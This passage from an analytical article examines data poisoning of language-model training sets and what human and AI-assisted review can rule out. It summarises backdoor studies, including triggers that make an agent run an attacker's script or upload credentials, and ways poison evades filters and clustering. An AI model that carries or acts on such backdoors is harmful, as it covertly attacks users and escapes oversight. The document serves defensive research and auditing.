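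The 3.4% may overstate attackers' opportunity, since a page can display comments without accepting new ones from strangers. The researchers separately counted 372,883 pages with comment systems and found that 84,429 of them, or 23%, had forms that required no account. If only that share of the 3.4% were open to an attacker, the overall figure would fall to about 0.03%. Some websites also block automated posts in ways that an archived page does not show. But attackers could create accounts, and other developers' filters might let more through.

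The method can also show that poison can't enter the training data by a particular route. The researchers looked at more than a million advertising slots in archived pages and found no text advertisements, because the archive stores pages before the advertisements load. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, they still found no advertiser's text that a crawler would have kept. A curator deciding how to allocate 1,000 reviews could use results like these to prioritize comments over advertisements.

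### Testing with poison from the web

Poison written for an experiment may differ from what attackers use. In a November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by testing the output of three tools already in use. One was Poison Fountain, a service that feeds faulty text and code to crawlers. The other two were tarpits, programs that trap a crawler in an endless maze of generated pages.

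The researchers reconstructed four public filtering pipelines. The one for StarCoder2, a family of code-writing models, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code.

The FineWeb filters caught 87% of the service's text, while the StarCoder2 filters caught only 6.4% of the code. For every 100 documents caught, about 15 would get through the FineWeb filters and more than 1,400 would get through the StarCoder2 filters. The StarCoder2 filters also barely distinguished the poison from ordinary code. By the identity given at the start, the poisoned share of the accepted code would be 0.936 ÷ 0.950, or about 99%, of what it was before filtering.

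The researchers conclude that these pipelines select documents by their form and don't check whether the content is correct. In the hand check mentioned earlier, annotators judged 68.0% of Poison Fountain's documents defective (66.5% for code). The annotators' agreement was 0.92, where 1 would be perfect, so careful readers could apply the definition consistently. Language models did much worse on the same task. Their agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

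A curator who uses documents from a service like this as planted poison has to decide whether to count all of them as poison or only the defective ones. If defects don't affect survival, 936 of 1,000 code documents from the service would survive filtering, and about 620 of those would be defective.

Even testing with poison from a real tool measures the catch rate only for the version tested. At first, 16.4% of the tarpits' output survived screening. After the researchers made one small change to it, 91.9% survived. A curator who had tested only the original would expect about 20 documents to get through for every 100 caught, but with the changed version more than 1,100 would.

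Zhang and colleagues also searched real datasets for poison. Using the web addresses of three deployed tools, which people had disclosed on Reddit, they found 564 distinct documents from the tools in Common Crawl. They then looked for those captures in FineWeb and found one among more than 443 million documents. It was a page that Common Crawl had captured in early 2025 from a tarpit called Nepenthes.

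A random sample of 1,000 documents would have had about a 1 in 443,000 chance of including that page. Tracing works far better when the curator knows where the poison came from, and it shows directly that some got through. But it gives only a minimum for how much did, because FineWeb could contain any number of pages from tools whose addresses nobody disclosed, and a search for known captures would find none of them.

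### Unknown kinds and unknown numbers of attempts

With enough plants, a curator can tightly bound how often the screen misses a given kind of poison. If the screen catches all 299 plants of that kind, the 95% upper bound on the share it would miss is 1%. This assumes that the plants are a fair sample of that kind and that the screen treats each one independently.

The number of poisoned documents that reach the model also depends on how many an attacker publishes. A 1% miss rate lets through about 100 documents out of 10,000, or 10,000 out of a million. When people check what a poison detector flags, the confirmed catches help the curator estimate the number of attempts. Ordinary quality filters don't help with this, because nobody reads the billions of pages they discard. HALFLIFE also can't estimate how many comments attackers have posted, only the chance that one gets through. Graf and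 colleagues estimate that to get 250 documents, the number that worked in Anthropic's experiment, into the training data, an attacker would have to try posting on between 100,000 and a million pages.

Some evidence suggests that a method that works well overall also works on the less common kinds of document. Grossman and Cormack found that when their software had retrieved nearly all the relevant documents in a collection, it had also retrieved nearly all of those on each sub-topic and in each file format. Other researchers later reproduced the result. But the documents' writers weren't trying to get past a classifier, and somebody had to recognise each sub-topic before measuring recall on it. *Recall, Magical Thinking, and the Assessment of eDiscovery* defends recall as a measure but accepts this second limit: "Documents that we do not know cannot affect any measurement."

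Another part of Zhang and colleagues' study shows how badly a search can do on kinds of posts its designers left out. To find Reddit posts about actions against AI, they searched 931,640 posts for 46 known tools and actions. They then estimated the search's recall by checking 2,000 random posts it had not matched. Estimated recall was 100% for posts about tarpits and posts about tools that disguise images from AI models. It was only 9% for posts about opting out of AI training, which often name no tool, and 2% for a miscellaneous category. If they had tested the search by planting posts that named known tools, they would have estimated its recall at close to 100%.

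The random sample exposed the gap because it didn't depend on the list of known tools. But each of the 2,000 posts represented about 450 unmatched ones, so even if the sample contained no missed posts of some kind, there could have been up to about 1,360 of them. A curator's random sample could likewise reveal a kind of poison that nobody had thought to plant, but only if it were common. If an unknown attack had put 250 documents into the web corpus, a test with planted poison wouldn't reveal it, and a random sample of 1,000 documents would almost certainly miss it.

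## How few poisoned documents matter, and whether a sample can rule them out

Sceptics of sampling cite attacks as small as 250 documents, which would make up less than three millionths of the web corpus.

### Where the figure of 250 comes from

The figure comes from Anthropic's gibberish experiment, which Souly, Rando and colleagues describe in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Earlier studies had usually assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%. Anthropic calls this unrealistic because developers train larger models on more data, so an attacker would have to plant more documents to keep the same share. For the largest model in the experiment, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents.

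The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

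They then compared what each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably broken text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

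A second test used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. The researchers took a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and continued its training with 0.1% to 5% of the data poisoned. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned records to pass 80% success, whether the whole set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records. The number needed depended more on the training settings than on the size of the set. In sets of 1,000 records, raising the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes with each example, lowered it from 90 to 20.

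Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few simple behaviours and that more complex ones may need more poisoned data. They also didn't show that a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only after a trigger) would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a product. In a small simulation of that training, they taught the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models to answer German questions in English. About 100 examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%.

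### A more harmful behaviour

Hu, Hu and colleagues tested both of these open points in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on text from FineWeb, then used clean data to turn each into an agent that carries out requests by writing computer commands. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

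The researchers tried two triggers. One was a string of unusual characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. The most effective poisoned documents stated the rule as a fact in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix.

When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the backdoor survived all the later training. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once on 92.7% of prompts with the file path and 10.5% of prompts with the unusual characters. But 0.1% of this corpus was about 500,000 documents. In five runs with only 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded.

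The lowest poisoning rate in the main series was 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. In a single training run at that rate, the trigger, a string of unusual characters, made the model produce the command at least once on 1.4% of prompts and in 0.07% of individual attempts. The model never produced the command without the trigger.

Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share explains the results for the unusual characters:

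| Model parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poisoned share of tokens | Prompts on which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
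| 4 billion | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 10.5% |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters did better with 50,000 poisoned documents than with ten times as many in a larger corpus. Much of this may be chance, because each row at 0.1% is an average of three runs and every other row is a single run. For the largest model, the three runs at 0.1% ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Document length also complicates the comparison between the two studies. The 2,500 documents averaged about 200 tokens each, or roughly 500,000 tokens in total. The 250 gibberish documents were much longer and contained about 420,000 tokens. The amounts of poisoned text were similar, but a reviewer who samples documents at random is ten times as likely to draw one of the 2,500 as one of the 250.

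The agent study doesn't show that 250 documents are harmless to larger models. At a poison rate of 0.1%, success with the file path rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Commercial models are far larger than any in either study.

### How much a curator would have to read

Suppose an accepted set contains K poisoned documents and reviewers read a random share f of the set. Each poisoned document stays out of the sample with probability 1 − f, so all K stay out with probability of about (1 − f)ᴷ. Setting this to 5% gives the share that reviewers must read, and find clean, to exclude K or more poisoned documents with 95% confidence:

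**(1 − f)ᴷ = 0.05**

**f = 1 − 0.05^(1/K)**

For K = 250, 0.05^(1/250) is 0.9881, so f is 1.19%. That is about 1.19 million documents from the web corpus, but about 120 records from the fine-tuning set. The formula doesn't depend on the collection's size, so a curator has to read the same share of any large collection to rule out the same number of poisoned documents.

The table gives the number of clean reviews needed for four values of K. Reading times are based on 50 documents an hour and a 2,000-hour working year. The figures for the fine-tuning set use the hypergeometric distribution, which lowers them slightly.

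| Poisoned documents to exclude | Share to review | Reviews of the web corpus | Reading time | Reviews of the fine-tuning set | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 25.9 million | 259 years | 2,588 | 52 hours |
| 50 | 5.8% | 5.8 million | 58 years | 581 | 12 hours |
| 250 | 1.19% | 1.19 million | 12 years | 118 | 2.4 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 299,000 | 3 years | 29 | 35 minutes |

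The sceptics are right about the web corpus. A budget of 1,000 reviews is less than a thousandth of what is needed. A rich developer could pay for twelve years of reading, but it would have to pay again for the next crawl.

A thousand reviews cover a tenth of the fine-tuning set. If the set contained 28 poisoned records, the sample would miss all of them with probability 0.9²⁸, or 5.2%. With 29 the probability is 4.7%, so 1,000 clean reviews rule out 29 or more with 95% confidence. That threshold is well below the 50 to 90 records that changed GPT-3.5's language, but above the 20 that worked at the highest learning rate. Ruling out 20 would take about 1,390 clean reviews.

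Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus matters most when the corpus is large. Reviewers can rule out a poisoned share of 0.1% in any large corpus by checking about 3,000 documents and finding none poisoned. Ruling out 250 poisoned documents takes 1.19 million such checks if the corpus has 100 million documents and 119 million if it has 10 billion.

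The most successful agent attack used 500,000 poisoned documents. If an attacker needed that many to poison the web corpus, they would make up 0.5% of it, and a sample of 1,000 documents would include at least one of them 99.3% of the time. If the attacker needed only the same share as in the agent attack, 0.1%, the chance would fall to 63%. This treats a share of tokens as a share of documents. A curator who can review 1,000 documents would therefore have a good chance of finding an attack of either size, but almost no chance of finding one with 2,500 documents.

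If reviewers recognise only a fraction s of the poisoned records they read, the share they need to read rises from f to f ÷ s, and even reading the whole set may not be enough. For example, if reviewers recognise one quarter of poisoned records and read all 10,000 records in a fine-tuning set, they still have a 5.6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of missing all ten poisoned ones. That chance is higher if the ten follow one pattern.

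### Whether a number is the right target

To use the formula, a curator has to choose K, and published experiments don't agree on one value. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, trying to make it upload a user's credentials to an attacker whenever the date in its instructions was 2026. They used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned conversations and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time.

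No run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data. Runs commonly succeeded at about 1,000. This supports the view that number matters more than share, but the number is more than ten times what it took to teach GPT-3.5 to switch languages. Chance also had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs on the same mixture finished with almost the same training error, yet the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

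Other fine-tuning studies found similar variation. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that 100 poisoned examples gave at least 99% success in some scenarios, while 200 gave less than 8% in others. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples were drawn from a single pool, even though each set was the same size. An attacker who can test several sets before publishing one may therefore need fewer documents than experiments with randomly chosen poison suggest.

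For at least one attack, the percentage of training examples that are poisoned may matter more than the number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that fine-tunes a model to favour a chosen subject. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. The researchers conclude that the attack depends on percentage, but the result could also mean that 2,000 poisoned examples were already enough for the attack to reach full strength.

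#### When clean data makes poison stronger

The same poisoned records can be harmless in one dataset and harmful in another. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of numbers, so the records contained no German. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 5,000 of these records, and it never answered in German.

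When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by a model without the German instruction, the newly trained model answered Michael's ordinary questions in German 72.0% of the time. It still answered everyone else in English. Training on the 5,000 poisoned records alone for just as many steps produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the change. Without clean data, even twenty times as many poisoned records produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

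The researchers suggest that clean records help the model work out what the poison has in common. In the poisoned records, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can attribute the hidden tendency to the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. Clean records contain the same task without the tendency, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express this in a simple statistical model, where L is the share of the tendency that shows up when Michael asks an ordinary question:

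**L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/P + c/(a + qC))**

P and C are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the tendency to the task and to the name, respectively. Using the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% with 5,000 poisoned records alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean records raises it to 76%, while adding unrelated records (q = 0) leaves it at 3%.

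The experiments fit this pattern. When general instructions replaced the clean number lists, the German answers disappeared. The effect still required at least about 500 poisoned records among 100,000 clean ones. It also appeared with old and modern bird names, and in a small image classifier. But the language-model experiments covered only fine-tuning of two small models, so nobody knows whether it happens in pretraining.

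A curator who tested a suspicious batch by training a model on it alone could wrongly conclude that it was safe. For this reason, Clarke and colleagues warn against auditing part of a dataset in isolation. Human review would hardly help either, because the reviewer would see only a name and a list of numbers.

#### When catching more poison changes little

Leaving fewer poisoned examples in the training data doesn't always reduce the harm, either. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) studied an attack that changes only the labels of training images. It makes a classifier mistake dogs for cats, for example, when a picture contains a faint pattern. They deleted the images that an audit marked as suspicious, retrained the classifier and measured how often the attack still worked.

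In one test, the attacker knew which audit to expect and chose labels to evade it. That audit caught 28.4% of the altered labels, and the attack still worked 24% of the time. With a different audit, which caught 45.0%, the attack worked 22% of the time, but the difference in success rate could be chance. Either audit lowered the attack's success rate by only four or five percentage points compared with deleting nothing.

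A threshold would explain this, because removing some of the poison changes little if enough remains for the attack to work. Dey and Islam didn't test that explanation, and they studied one attack on one collection of small images. In a different test, where the attacker wasn't trying to evade the audit, deletion reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 0.2%. Even so, halving the bound on poisoned documents may not halve the risk.

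A count of poisoned documents is still a better target than a percentage for most of the attacks described here, as long as the curator doesn't treat 250 as a safety limit. The curator has to choose K for a particular kind of training and a particular harm, and leave a wide margin.

### The case for controlling sources

Sceptics would rather control where documents come from than find a few bad ones afterwards. Hu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the provenance of training data, the record of where each document came from, as part of the finished agent's security. That means preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text, as well as screening for poison. They say screening alone is difficult because a filter would need nearly perfect recall to stop an attack that needs so few documents.

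Their agent attack is also hard for a filter to detect, because the documents are ordinary prose and the file-path trigger contains no strange characters. A rule about which sources to accept works regardless of what the poison looks like. If it keeps an attacker from getting anything into the training data, the curator doesn't need to recognise a poisoned list of numbers.

This argument assumes that attackers can't write to the trusted sources, but they often can. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27% of a widely used pretraining dataset. They also point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

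Graf and colleagues also point out that pages with public comments contain text by strangers, so a site's reputation doesn't cover everything on its pages. A curator who relies on provenance would need to know who wrote each part of a page, or remove the comments before accepting it.

Provenance records should also stay outside the training text. Clarke and colleagues suggest that when a developer mixes data from several sources, a distinctive template or tag could act as a trigger for any bad tendency in one of those sources. They propose removing or standardising such features before mixing, but have not tested this.

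Strict rules about sources also reduce the available data. A developer that accepted only signed, checked documents might have too few to train a large model, but it can't vouch for most authors on the open web. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, because clean data "cannot be guaranteed". Pallakonda and colleagues built such a monitor. It caught every instance of the only malicious command they tested, a credential upload, and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. It wouldn't help with a model that gives biased answers, because giving an answer doesn't involve running a command.

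### How samplers can use information about sources

A defender of sampling can accept most of this and use provenance to decide where to sample. The formula limits the poisoned share of a pile, so ruling out a given number of poisoned documents takes fewer reviews when the pile is smaller. A thousand clean reviews can rule out 250 poisoned documents in a pile of up to about 84,000. If a curator could vouch for the rest of the web corpus and set aside 84,000 risky documents, such as pages from recently sold domains, a thousand reviews would be enough.

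But that pile is less than 0.1% of the corpus, so the curator would have to trust the sources of the rest. If the risky part contained a million documents, ruling out 250 poisoned ones would take about 11,900 reviews.

The fine-tuning set is a much better candidate. Suppose 20 contractors each wrote 500 of its 10,000 records, and the curator has good reason to trust 16 of them. The other four wrote 2,000 records, so 1,000 reviews cover half. If five of those records were poisoned, the sample would miss all five with probability 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. A clean result would rule out five or more poisoned records among the 2,000, whereas a sample of the same size from the whole set would rule out only 29 or more. It would provide no evidence about the trusted contractors' records.

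A curator can also sample documents source by source, but choosing the sources at random doesn't help. Suppose the web corpus came from 200,000 sites with 500 documents each, and one site held all 250 poisoned documents. If the curator read ten documents from each of 100 randomly chosen sites, the chance of including the poisoned site would be 1 in 2,000. A simple random sample of 1,000 documents would have a better chance of including a poisoned document, at 1 in 400.

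The improvement comes from knowing which sites to suspect. If the curator could narrow the search to 100 sites that included the poisoned one, reading ten documents from each would find poison 99.9% of the time. This assumes that the attacker concentrated the poisoned documents on one site. If the attacker had instead placed one on each of 250 sites, reading ten documents from any one of those sites would have only a 2% chance of finding it.

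Grouping documents by content instead of source could catch an attack spread over many sites. A program could cluster documents that have similar wording or share a rare string, and people could read a few from each suspicious cluster. The 250 gibberish documents all contained the same odd trigger, so a search for recurring rare strings might well group them.

An attacker can make clustering much harder by varying the text. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their documents from 500,000 combinations of 20 broad subjects, 500 topics within each subject and 50 styles, including changelogs and forum answers. They also varied the file paths. Clustering by topic or style would have split the poisoned documents across thousands of groups. As with suspect sites, a curator would need some idea of what the poisoned documents had in common before reading any of them.

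A random sample of the whole web corpus can still rule out widespread failures. If 1,000 sampled documents are clean, the curator can exclude any visible fault that affects more than about 0.3% of the corpus, such as a content farm like the Slovak one or a software error that let a large batch of obvious spam skip the screen. The curator needs no information about sources, only reviewers who can recognise the fault. But an attacker who needs 250 documents has no reason to publish 300,000, so a clean sample is better evidence against accidents than against a careful attack.

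## Whether AI labels can stretch a small human budget

A language model can read far more documents than people can for the same money. The model, which researchers call a judge when it is used this way, labels every document in the accepted set as poisoned or clean, and people check 1,000 of the labels. A formula then combines the model's labels with the human reviews, in the hope of a much better estimate than the 1,000 reviews could give alone.

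The image-sharing site Pinterest has run a related system daily for more than a year to estimate the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. A language model labels each day's sample, and people check a random subset of the labels. Labeling this way costs less than a tenth as much as human review, and the model's accuracy was within about 3% of human reviewers'.

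An AI judge would probably do worse at detecting poison, because poison can read normally and still be wrong, like the text and code from the poisoning service that Zhang and colleagues studied. The curator therefore has to correct for the judge's mistakes.

### Subtracting the judge's known errors

The simplest correction uses two error rates. Let r be the judge's recall and f its false-flag rate, the share of clean documents it flags. If a share p of the accepted set is poisoned, then:

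**flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)**

**p = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)**

The second line is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose a judge with 90% recall and a false-flag rate of 0.1% flags 100 of the 10,000 records in the fine-tuning set. The corrected share of poisoned records is (0.01 − 0.001) ÷ 0.899, or about 1%, which is about 100 records.

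When poison is rarer, false flags make up more of the raw flag rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views break a policy and the false-flag rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are wrong. Poor recall distorts the raw rate less, because missing a tenth of the violations can lower it by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its instructions to the model mainly to avoid false flags.

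If the web corpus of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, the same judge would flag 225 of them and about 100,000 clean documents. The raw count would be about 400 times the true number. The correction would recover the true 250 only if the curator knew f exactly. An error of one in a million in f would move the estimate by about 110 documents. By the usual sample-size formula, measuring f that precisely would take 3.8 billion labelled clean documents, 38 times as many as the corpus contains.

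With 1,000 human labels, the curator would expect to see about one false flag, which would give an exact 95% interval for f from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The corrected estimate could then range from zero to about 109,000 poisoned documents, and even that range assumes that recall is 90%.

The documents used to measure the judge's error rates also have to be drawn the same way as the main sample. If the judge makes more mistakes on suspicious content, a test set assembled for convenience will give the wrong rates. Pinterest draws its validation items by the same random procedure as its main sample. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate and corrects it only once the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. For the web corpus, the false-flag rate would be more than 99% of the measured rate.

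### Prediction-powered inference

Another method corrects the judge's average without estimating recall or the false-flag rate. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic formula. Let Y be the human label, 1 for poisoned and 0 for clean, and let J be the judge's label on the same scale:

**estimate = average of J over all N documents + average of (Y − J) over the n documents people checked**

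The first average is the judge's raw rate, and the second is how far the judge was off, on average, in a random sample. Over repeated samples, the second averages out to the true average of Y minus the true average of J, so the J terms cancel and leave the true poisoned share. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the checked documents are a random sample and their labels were not used to train the judge.

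An unbiased estimate can still be useless. In the web corpus, the judge's raw rate corresponds to about 100,225 documents, and each false flag in a sample of 1,000 subtracts 100,000. The sample almost never contains poison, so the result depends on how many false flags it happens to include:

| False flags in the sample | Chance | Estimated poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | About 100,000 |
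| One | 37% | About 225 |
| Two or more | 26% | About −100,000 or lower |

A refined version multiplies the judge's labels by a number λ, chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. The more the judge's labels vary together with the human ones, the larger λ is. In this example the best value is about 0.002, so the method gives the judge's labels almost no weight.

#### How many labels a judge saves

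Chen and colleagues derive a rule of thumb for the refined version. When the judge labels many more documents than people do, it saves a fraction of the human labels equal to about ρ², the squared correlation between its labels and the human ones. A judge with ρ² of 0.5 halves the number of human labels needed for the same precision.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply the same rule to comparisons of machine-translation systems. They point out that because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save labels, as long as its scores help predict their judgments.

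For rare poison, the rule reduces to something easier to interpret. Let q be the share of documents the judge flags. The variance of the human labels is about p, the variance of the judge's labels is about q, and their covariance is about r × p. So:

**ρ² ≈ (r × p)² ÷ (p × q) = r × (r × p ÷ q)**

The term in brackets is the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, so the saving is roughly the judge's recall times its precision. The table applies Chen and colleagues' full formula to a judge with 90% recall and a false-flag rate of 0.1%.

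| Poisoned share of the documents | Share of flags that are correct | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 88% |
| 1% | 90% | 81% |
| 0.1% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 7% |
| 0.00025% (250 in 100 million) | 0.2% | 0.2% |

In the web corpus, the judge's labels explain about 0.2% of the variance, so they save two of the 1,000 reviews. To save half of the reviews, the judge would have to raise no more than about 180 false flags in the entire corpus, which is fewer than two per million clean documents.

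Chen and colleagues show that for yes-or-no labels, the refined version already reaches the theoretical limit for estimates that combine a random sample of human labels with a judge's predictions, so a cleverer formula would not help.

The usual confidence interval is also unreliable here. It assumes that estimates from repeated samples follow a bell curve, and it uses the variation in the human labels to estimate that curve's width. With 250 poisoned documents in the web corpus, 99.75% of random samples of 1,000 would contain none. All the human labels and the calculated λ would then be 0, and the 95% interval would run from zero to zero. Gao and colleagues offer a test for small samples that doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does assume that the data are symmetric around their average, which isn't true of labels that are almost all 0. The curator would do better with the exact bound from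 the human labels alone, which is still about 299,000 documents.

### Reading suspicious documents more often

The theoretical limit applies when people read a simple random sample. A curator can learn more from 1,000 reviews by sampling suspicious documents more often and correcting the estimate for this uneven sampling.

If document i has a chance pᵢ of selection on each of m draws, the estimated number of poisoned documents is:

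**(1 ÷ m) × sum of (Yᵢ ÷ pᵢ) over the draws**

A document that is ten times as likely as average to be drawn counts for a tenth as much if it turns out to be poisoned. On each draw, a poisoned document with selection probability pᵢ contributes 1/pᵢ if it is selected and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is one. The estimate is unbiased even if the suspicion scores are poor, provided every document has some chance of selection.

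Pinterest's system does this with existing safety classifiers, which give each item a risk score. An item's weight in the draw is its number of views times the sum of its risk score and a small constant. The constant allows items with a score of zero to be drawn. The score affects which items the language model labels, but not the labels it gives them. A curator estimating a number of documents would leave out the views, or replace them with the number of times the training run will repeat each document.

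Using the scores raised the share of violating items in Pinterest's samples by 6 to 11 times across three policy areas, with the number of labels held fixed. In a simulation of 300,000 items, of which about 0.5% were violating, using the scores narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. When Dobi and colleagues made the simulated scores less accurate, the estimates stayed right on average and the intervals widened by 27% to 63%.

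Favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. When the researchers raised the scores to the fourth power, a fifth of the sampled items were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores. A few items with a tiny chance of selection had very large weights, so each estimate depended on whether one of them was sampled.

For the web corpus, a curator could use the judge's verdict as a crude score and spend 500 reviews on the 100,000 or so flagged documents and 500 on the other 99.9 million. Each poisoned document found in the flagged group would count as about 200 in the estimate, and each found in the rest as about 200,000. Reviewers would find about one poisoned document on average, whereas a simple random sample of 1,000 has a 1 in 400 chance of containing any. The standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies between samples,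 would fall from 5,000 documents to about 2,200. Simple random sampling would need about 5,000 reviews to match that.

So weighted sampling stretches the review budget for an estimate, but it raises the upper bound. If reviewers found all 500 sampled unflagged documents clean, the unflagged group could still contain about 597,000 poisoned documents. That is twice the bound from a simple random sample of 1,000, because only half of the reviews went to the unflagged group, which makes up nearly all of the corpus.

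Pinterest can also label far larger samples because a language model does the labelling. It typically labels between 10,000 and 100,000 items a day for each policy. Dobi and colleagues still list very rare violations as a limitation, and their remedies include labelling more items and combining a week of results.

### Confident intervals that miss the truth

In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how badly these methods can fail on rare events. Their method combines weighted sampling with a prediction-based correction. It chooses items for labelling one at a time, favours those a model is least certain about, and updates the model after each label. It spreads half of the selection probability evenly over all remaining items, so none is excluded.

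The researchers tested it on eight datasets with known true answers. One contained 142,404 credit card transactions, 223 of them fraudulent. At the smallest budget, about 3,560 labels, they ran each method 1,000 times and counted how often its 95% interval contained the true fraud rate.

| Method | How it chooses what to label | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Active Inference | By model uncertainty, from all remaining items | 64.6% |
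| Sequential Active Inference | By model uncertainty, in a fixed order | 82.0% |
| Prediction-Powered Active Testing | By a model-based rule, from all remaining items | 63.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | At random | 92.1% |
| Uniform sampling, no model | At random | 92.1% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that part of the problem was fraud that the model scored as very unlikely to be fraud. It initially gave 39 of the 223 fraudulent transactions less than a 1% chance of being fraudulent, so the methods seldom selected them. A sample with none of the 39 tends to produce an estimate that is too low. It also shows less variation, which tends to make the interval too narrow.

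On the other seven datasets, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. But the new method was less precise than uniform sampling on two of them, one about chemical compounds tested against HIV and the other about victims of online scams.

The fraud data was a much easier case than the web corpus. A uniform sample at the smallest budget would contain between five and six fraudulent transactions on average. A random sample of 1,000 documents from a web corpus with 250 poisoned documents would contain an average of 0.0025 poisoned documents.

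### What a clean verdict from the judge is worth

A curator could use the judge to split the corpus into flagged and unflagged documents rather than combining the labels. People would read the flagged documents and remove the poison, so any remaining poison would be in the unflagged ones.

Using a judge this way works very well for finding poison. About one in 445 flagged documents would be poisoned, compared with one in 400,000 in the whole corpus. At 50 documents an hour, a person could read all 100,225 flagged documents in about a year and, if they recognised every poisoned one among them, remove 225 of the corpus's 250 poisoned documents.

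The judge removed 90% of the poison, but the curator still wouldn't know that only 25 poisoned documents remained. The unflagged group contains 99.9 million documents, and reviewing 1,000 of them and finding no poison gives an upper bound of about 298,800 poisoned documents, almost the same as before the judge was used.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale with the fine-tuning set. Suppose 100 of its 10,000 records are poisoned and the judge flags 90 of them, along with 10 clean ones. Reading the flagged records takes two hours and leaves 900 reviews for the other 9,900 records. If none of the 900 reviewed records is poisoned, the upper bound on what remains is 31 poisoned records, although the actual number is 10. That bound is slightly higher than the 28 that would come from reviewing 1,000 records from the whole set and finding none poisoned.

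To get a tighter bound, the curator has to assume something about the judge's recall. Suppose reviewers have confirmed 225 poisoned documents among those flagged in the web corpus. The formula used with planted poison then gives the number left among the unflagged:

| Assumed recall of the judge | Poisoned documents left |
|---|---|
| 90% | 25 |
| 50% | 225 |
| 10% | 2,025 |
| 1% | 22,275 |

The 1,000 clean reviews rule out only a recall below about 0.08%, at which more than 299,000 poisoned documents would remain, so they aren't enough to determine which row is right.

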